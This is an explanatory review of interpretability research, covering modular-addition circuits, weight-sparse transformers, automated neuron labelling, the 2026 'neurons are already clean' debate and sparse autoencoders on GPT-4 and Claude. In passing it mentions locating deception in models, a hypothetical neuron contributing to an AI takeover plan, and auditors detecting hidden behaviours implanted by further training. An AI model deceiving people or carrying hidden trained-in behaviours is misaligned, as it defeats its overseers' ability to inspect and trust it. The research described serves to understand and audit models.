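*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That seems fair for the 113 numbers, but the network has no tokens for any others, so it could not attempt 114 + 1. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

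### A second method for the same sums

How far one such result generalises to other networks depends partly on whether the universality hypothesis is true. This is the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that if the hypothesis were false, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because researchers would have to start again with every network. Modular addition was an obvious task on which to test the hypothesis.

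Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions. With ordinary attention, a typical network used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to give every input token equal weight, the resulting network added just as accurately by another method, which they call the Pizza.

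An ordinary 12-hour dial shows how the Pizza works. The network takes the point midway between the two numbers on the dial. For 1 and 3, this point lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. For 12 and 4, it lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. For 7 and 9, which add up to 16, or 4 on the dial, it lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply values together, which attention makes possible.

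The Pizza has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores show the same thing:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used it to tell the methods apart. When they kept a single circle (one frequency) in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, since each circle is weak on different inputs and the others can compensate. The ordinary network got every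 sum right with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on the sums held back for checking, so nobody could have detected the switch from their answers. They also all arranged the numbers in clean circles, which only about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks did. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The test for a clean circle was strict, but Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the remaining networks mostly unexplained.

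Later researchers have argued that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and together they pick out one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives from the equations that the Pizza's disc is a flattened copy of a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that other networks use for the same sums. These arguments preserve a form of universality, at least for modular addition, which is all that the torus study covers. But the Clock and Pizza descriptions still predict different mistakes when someone removes a circle, so predicting how a particular network will fail requires knowing which one applies.

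Training also favours some methods over others. *Learning the identity* (2026) studied small networks that had to output their own input. In the obvious solution, every layer passes its input along unchanged. Gradient descent, with the random noise from training on samples, tended instead towards solutions in which an earlier layer heavily transforms the input and a later one undoes the change. It favoured the same structures from different random starting points. The study could not determine in general when its theory predicts which solution training reaches.

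### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent found a compact method for modular addition, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a case where it did not. Each network in the paper draws one image. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image, and plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel produces a picture of what that neuron does.

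One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next batch. The program then mutated the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons. There was no target image, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it new random parameters and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull pixel by pixel, which produced an image that looks identical.

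In the Picbreeder network's neurons, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The copy's neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. When Kumar and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, the change could open the skull's mouth or make it wink in the Picbreeder network, but in the copy it distorted the image in meaningless ways. They call the copy's internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones.

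Because superposition could hide order from anyone looking at single neurons, Kumar and colleagues also examined the copy along other directions, including random ones in parameter space, and it was still disordered. The cause is less clear, because Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways at once: it had no fixed goal, it started from tiny networks, and its users presumably liked symmetrical pictures. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley ran the same kind of evolution with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and got more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a target matters more than gradient descent as such. Training on a single image also creates little pressure to represent symmetry only once. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually unify its representations of the two halves, much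 as the modular addition network replaced its memorised sums with a single method.

They suspect that language models have similar internals, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 gets both right, though we cannot tell from its answers whether it has one method for all objects or several that all happen to work. Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured models to be clumsy where training data is scarce, particularly at the frontiers of knowledge. Astra's contribution to the proof about prime gaps does not fit that expectation well, though it does not reveal Astra's internals.

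Most follow-up work has accepted the hypothesis and built on it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates it in causal terms, as a difference that only interventions expose. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested a practical consequence by training networks further on new targets. Over 20 rounds, networks from ordinary gradient descent lost their original performance much faster than networks with orderly internals, which lost only a little. The ordinary networks forgot much less when the new targets required scaling the entire output up or down, a change that any network of this type can make easily. So an internal arrangement may be orderly with respect to one kind of change and tangled with respect to another. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to prevent the disorder during training by adding a term to the loss that rewards activations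 a second network can compress, so the objective no longer depends only on outputs.

### OpenAI's sparse models

OpenAI has also changed the training rules for a language model to make its internals more readable. Its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes an ordinary trained network as a dense web of connections. To remove most of these connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and set all but the largest parameters to zero after every training step, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand is not zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

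The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone, holding every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right option a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well.

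One task is to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model reaches the end of the quoted text, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's, which determines the closing mark. Deleting the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

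The circuit for nested lists is more revealing. In Python, a list inside another list must end with two closing brackets. The model decides whether two are needed by taking an average, rather than by adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket, as a programmer would. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the result is high enough to call for two brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The full model did fail in this way. It also closed a flat list twice when a comment before the list contained an unmatched opening bracket. Dense models of similar ability failed on the long lists too, which suggests that they use a similar method. Anyone would have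 been unlikely to think of trying these inputs without first seeing the circuit.

Even in these models, the explanations become less certain as the tasks get harder. Gao and colleagues are confident about the quotation marks and "reasonably confident" about the brackets. For a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, they say only what they believe the model does. Each task took about a day of a researcher's time.

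Jacob Drori (2026) reproduced the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and then questioned whether the circuits match the model's true computations. His doubt is reasonable because the search freezes the rest of the model, and a circuit that works in isolation may not be what the full model uses. The same doubt applied to GPT-2's subnetworks. Gao and colleagues concede that their test is imperfect and that a stricter one is needed. The bracket failures are better evidence than the circuit's size because they occurred in the full model with nothing frozen.

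*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids part of this problem by examining what each parameter does in general instead of what it does on one chosen task. In a sparse model from the OpenAI study and another trained on short stories, a substantial share of the nonzero parameters could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Since the parameters set to zero need no explanation, a large fraction of all the parameters is accounted for.

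Sparse models are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" in a post on the difference between activation, circuit and weight sparsity. Better software could reduce the computing power needed, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They rule out using the method to build a leading model or to explain one in full.

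Gao and colleagues have therefore tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense model, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one experiment, the input contained a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single, translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. The two models' signals correspond well enough for a change in one to carry over to the other, but the dense model may not use the same circuit. The dense model also had only four layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96.

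Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, or to train bridged ones on a narrow topic such as deception. So far they have struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, commented on Gao's forum post about the study to ask how the approach would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, perhaps too large to understand without automated help. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

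## Attempts to say what each neuron does

OpenAI had already tried to automate part of this work in 2023 by using one language model to describe the neurons of another. In this kind of survey, researchers go through the neurons one at a time and label each one, rather than starting from a particular task. The labels would eventually give them a parts list for the whole model.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

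Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 first read passages of text together with the neuron's activation at every token and wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and simulated the neuron by guessing its activation at each token. Finally, a program scored the explanation by the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

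$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}.$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. The score is 1 if the guesses and the activations rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With invented numbers, the explanation about movies might do as follows on two different neurons:

| | She | loved | the | new | Marvel | film | Score |
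|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's guesses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | |
| Neuron A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.68 |

Neuron B responds only to the name "Marvel", so the explanation is much too broad for it but still scores 0.68. Leo Gao, who worked on the study, was the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

About 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. Explanations for 1.7 per cent of neurons scored at least 0.7, a correlation that accounts for about half of the variation in the activations.

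A low score did not prove that a neuron was hard to understand. GPT-4 might have missed a simple pattern, or described it correctly and then simulated it badly. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, and that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The 2023 figures therefore partly measured GPT-4's ability. However, the method worked worse on larger models, and The Decoder suggests this may be because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

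A high score was also weak evidence that an explanation was correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes two stricter tests of the same explanations. The first checks whether a neuron fires on every text that refers to the concept it is said to represent, and on no others. The second checks whether changing the neuron's activation changes what the model does with that concept. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates in the first test, and in the second, changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts.

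### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who proposed the 2023 study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated things.

The most famous such neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented it as an arbitrary mixture. When Cammarata looked at the images again, he saw that they all shared a V-shaped outline. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that it does not fire for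 a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V shape explains the response to the pool table, which the label "cats and cars" does not. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

A second piece of evidence from 2020 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons, in superposition, for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

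Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, which had the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. Under superposition, a network short of neurons would instead be expected to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

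The toy networks that demonstrated superposition could hardly have shown this pattern, because their features were independent random numbers with nothing in common to group them by. Real images contain many related things, so the InceptionV1 results are evidence about what happens with natural data, though only in one family of image models, and "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgment.

### Recursive generalisation

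Cammarata's rival explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things is "recursive generalisation". During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata and colleagues suggested the idea in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

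In another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, insulin and other things that come from Italy. The example also shows how the method can go wrong, because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any list. A theme is more credible if it predicts the neuron's response to inputs that nobody has yet looked at. The "pr" explanation did reasonably well by this standard, since the decoded addresses could easily have contained something else. Watching a neuron during training provides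 another check, because if its response to "do it yourself" grew out of its response to "diy", the response to "diy" should appear first.

Cammarata used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve". He now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next, because a neuron often opens or closes a route through the network. On this view, a label that lists only what activates a neuron leaves out much of what the neuron does.

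### What 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent measure

Cammarata's language-model figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate $g$ and a value $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

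If the gate is strongly negative, the first factor is close to zero and the neuron does almost nothing. If the gate is 4, the first factor is 3.93, so a value of 3 gives an activation of 11.8 and a value of −3 gives −11.8. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the stream, so at −11.8 it adds the negative of what it adds at 11.8. A neuron pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the audit counts poles rather than whole neurons.

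Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. About 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reported. A sample of that size is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference from 1.7 per cent.

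| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict well from its own explanation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, offshoots allowed | about 90% |

The 2023 survey tested whether a written explanation could predict a neuron's activations token by token, while the 2026 audits tested whether those activations had one main meaning. A neuron that responds only to Titanic stories would fail the first test if GPT-4 described it badly, and a neuron with one obvious meaning could pass the second despite a lot of unrelated weak activity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the essay a solid contribution, also rejects treating 1.7 and 90 per cent as directly comparable. Counting poles, the two ends of a neuron, instead of whole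 neurons also affects the result. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may still be unrelated.

Cammarata says in a note that the figure depends on how weak an activation an auditor includes and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, while its weak activations include text about other voyages and steam engines. His tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent. He advises against relying on any single number, and says he included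 one because early readers felt lost without it.

### The dispute and the technical paper

Some OpenAI employees were very enthusiastic about the essay, and one predicted that people would remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, during which Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

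Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that labels can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks, and neither label would hint at this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could check them all by hand.

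The essay anticipates some of these objections. Cammarata thinks that exactly where an auditor draws the line around one meaning matters little compared with why several things share a neuron. That is fair as part of his argument against superposition, but it does not help an outsider who wants to check the 90 per cent figure. He also expects a complete explanation to become easier as the work goes on, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than picking out one part of interest, such as deception. He also suggests that studying neurons this way might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this claim highly speculative.

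Goodfire published the technical paper on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of those neurons' activations to zero every time the model ran, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, although an average over ordinary text could hide a larger effect on rare or difficult passages.

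Tigges and colleagues also used a firmer test of whether a neuron has a single job. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into modes, each a different role in the computation. Two topics that look unrelated to a reader can belong to one mode if the model handles them in the same way. Most neurons had either one mode or one that far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

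AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. To test the descriptions, the researchers gave them to a second model, which could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is impressive, but the task is easier than it sounds, because a passage about Colorado looks very different from random text. Accuracy also means less when strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 per cent of passages and the second model is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only 16 per cent of its picks would be right.

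Another test is harder to pass by luck. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced its activations with ones a model had guessed from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired this way. Unlike the correlation scores of 2023, the result depends on how the neuron affects the model's predictions. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

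### From labelled neurons to a computation

Even if every label were accurate, researchers would still have to find out which neurons produce a particular answer and how they are connected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Many researchers had assumed that they had to replace the neurons with these features before tracing circuits.

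They used sentences that end just before a verb, such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" rather than "likes". For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they estimated how much it contributed to the preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates and fixed all the others at their average activation. With $m$ as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, they measured

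$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{none})},$$

where "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the gap is 5 for the whole model, 1 with none and 4.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else free. The same formula should then give nearly 0, which would mean that the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb.

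Earlier studies had found neurons much less useful, partly because they measured the output of an MLP layer, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activations together. Circuits made from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues then gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to the answer. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Weakening the "Texas" group, for example,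 made the model name the capital of another state. In most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The results show that some labels identify real steps in a computation, but not that the 23 neurons are the whole method, since the researchers chose them for their readable descriptions and left out the other 234. Even the chosen labels are approximate. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". The number of connections is a larger problem. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 neurons that contributed most and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

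A label can also describe only half of what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, on other companies' open models. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its automatic label describes only when it fires and does not mention John.

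Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, they found, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers can therefore interpret a model's knowledge even when it is spread across many neurons, and finding a single neuron for a fact does not show that the fact depends on it.

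Some uses of neuron labels do not require understanding the model's whole computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

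## Sparse autoencoders and the part they leave unexplained

Before the recent return to neurons, many researchers had stopped using them as the unit of analysis and instead tried to learn better units from a model's activations. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which was meant to recover the features a model stores in superposition.

### How the method works

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer and train the autoencoder on the recordings. The language model itself does not change. An encoder turns each activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one value per feature. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

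$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The $W$s are grids of learned parameters and the $b$s are lists of learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training lowers

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the feature values. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, an autoencoder with such a long list could simply copy its input, and nobody would learn anything from the result. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. People or language models label the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active.

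Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3, 2, 0.4), and three features, labelled "San Francisco", "bridge" and "French text", point along the three axes. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is 1 and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero.

| Features used | Values | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3, 2, 0.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.40 |
| San Francisco and bridge | 3, 2 | 0.16 | 5 | 5.16 |
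| The same two at lower values | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.66 | 4 | 4.66 |

Dropping the weak French feature adds 0.16 to the error but takes 0.4 off the penalty. The loss is lowest when the other two values also shrink by 0.5, so the best encoder for these directions subtracts 0.5 from every value and sets anything negative to zero. The autoencoder then rewrites the activation as 2.5 times "San Francisco" plus 1.5 times "bridge", underestimating both values.

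Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by replacing the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the example keeps the values 3 and 2 unchanged and has an error of 0.16.

A real autoencoder has far more features than the activation has numbers. Suppose we add a fourth feature to the example, pointing along the exact mixture of "San Francisco" and "bridge" in the second row, and someone labels it "Golden Gate Bridge". A single value of 3.61 replaces the 3 and the 2, and the loss drops from 5.16 to 3.77. Giving a common combination its own feature therefore lowers the loss, whether or not the language model treats that combination as one thing.

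### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. OpenAI and Anthropic published results on such models the following spring, within about two weeks of each other.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. Features in large autoencoders tend to stop activating during training and never recover. This happened to as many as 90 per cent of them in some trials, but better starting values and an extra term in the loss cut the share to 7 per cent in the largest autoencoder. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presents one feature that is active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The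 examples include a programmer's remark that every software system has warts and a religious text about the failings of churches. But many of the 16 million features had no clear pattern or also fired on unrelated text, and OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were using at the time. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token.

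The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in Russian, Korean and Greek, and on photographs of it, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

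A feature for errors in computer code provides a better test of whether a label is right, because researchers could both raise and lower its activation. The feature fired on bugs in several programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When researchers raised it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message, and when they lowered it far below zero on faulty code, Claude predicted what the code would have printed without the bug.

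In the bridge experiment, Templeton and colleagues labelled the feature from texts where it was active and then intervened where it was inactive, so the label predicted something new. Still, they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level the model does not reach by itself. The experiment therefore shows what the direction can do to Claude, but it is weaker evidence of the direction's role in ordinary answers. They also chose their main examples for being easy to interpret.

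### Measuring what is missing

The Claude autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. A stricter test replaces the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the language model's predictions become.

Researchers had often scored this substitution relative to replacing the activation with zeros. OpenAI's largest autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent, but zeros damage the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If a model's loss were 2 normally and 12 with zeros, 98.2 per cent would mean a loss of 2.18. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the substitution. It was about 10 per cent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. By this measure,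 most of the improvement from the last nine-tenths of the computing power depended on the part of the activation that the autoencoder left out.

A longer list of features helps, but apparently only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of many GPT-4 autoencoders. If 32 features may be active at each token, it simplifies to

$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20,$$

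where $n$ is the number of features. A list of 16 million features would leave about 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, a billion would leave 25 per cent, and an endless list would still leave 20 per cent. The last two figures go well beyond the sizes OpenAI tested. The constant may reflect activity with no sparse structure at all, which Gao and colleagues compare to noise. In a 2026 survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list a similar constant of 19 per cent for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

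The unexplained share of variation is only a rough guide to how much of the behaviour is missing, because a large activation may have very little effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variation had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation used two.

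### Dark matter

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah compared the autoencoder to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars, and called the features too rare for it to extract a kind of "dark matter". Anthropic had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street corners there, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as it had found. Claude could also list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion active features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Finding all the features in every layer would probably take more computing power than training Claude did.

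Even when a concept has no feature of its own, other features can together provide the same information. For example, someone could identify New York City from the features "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State".

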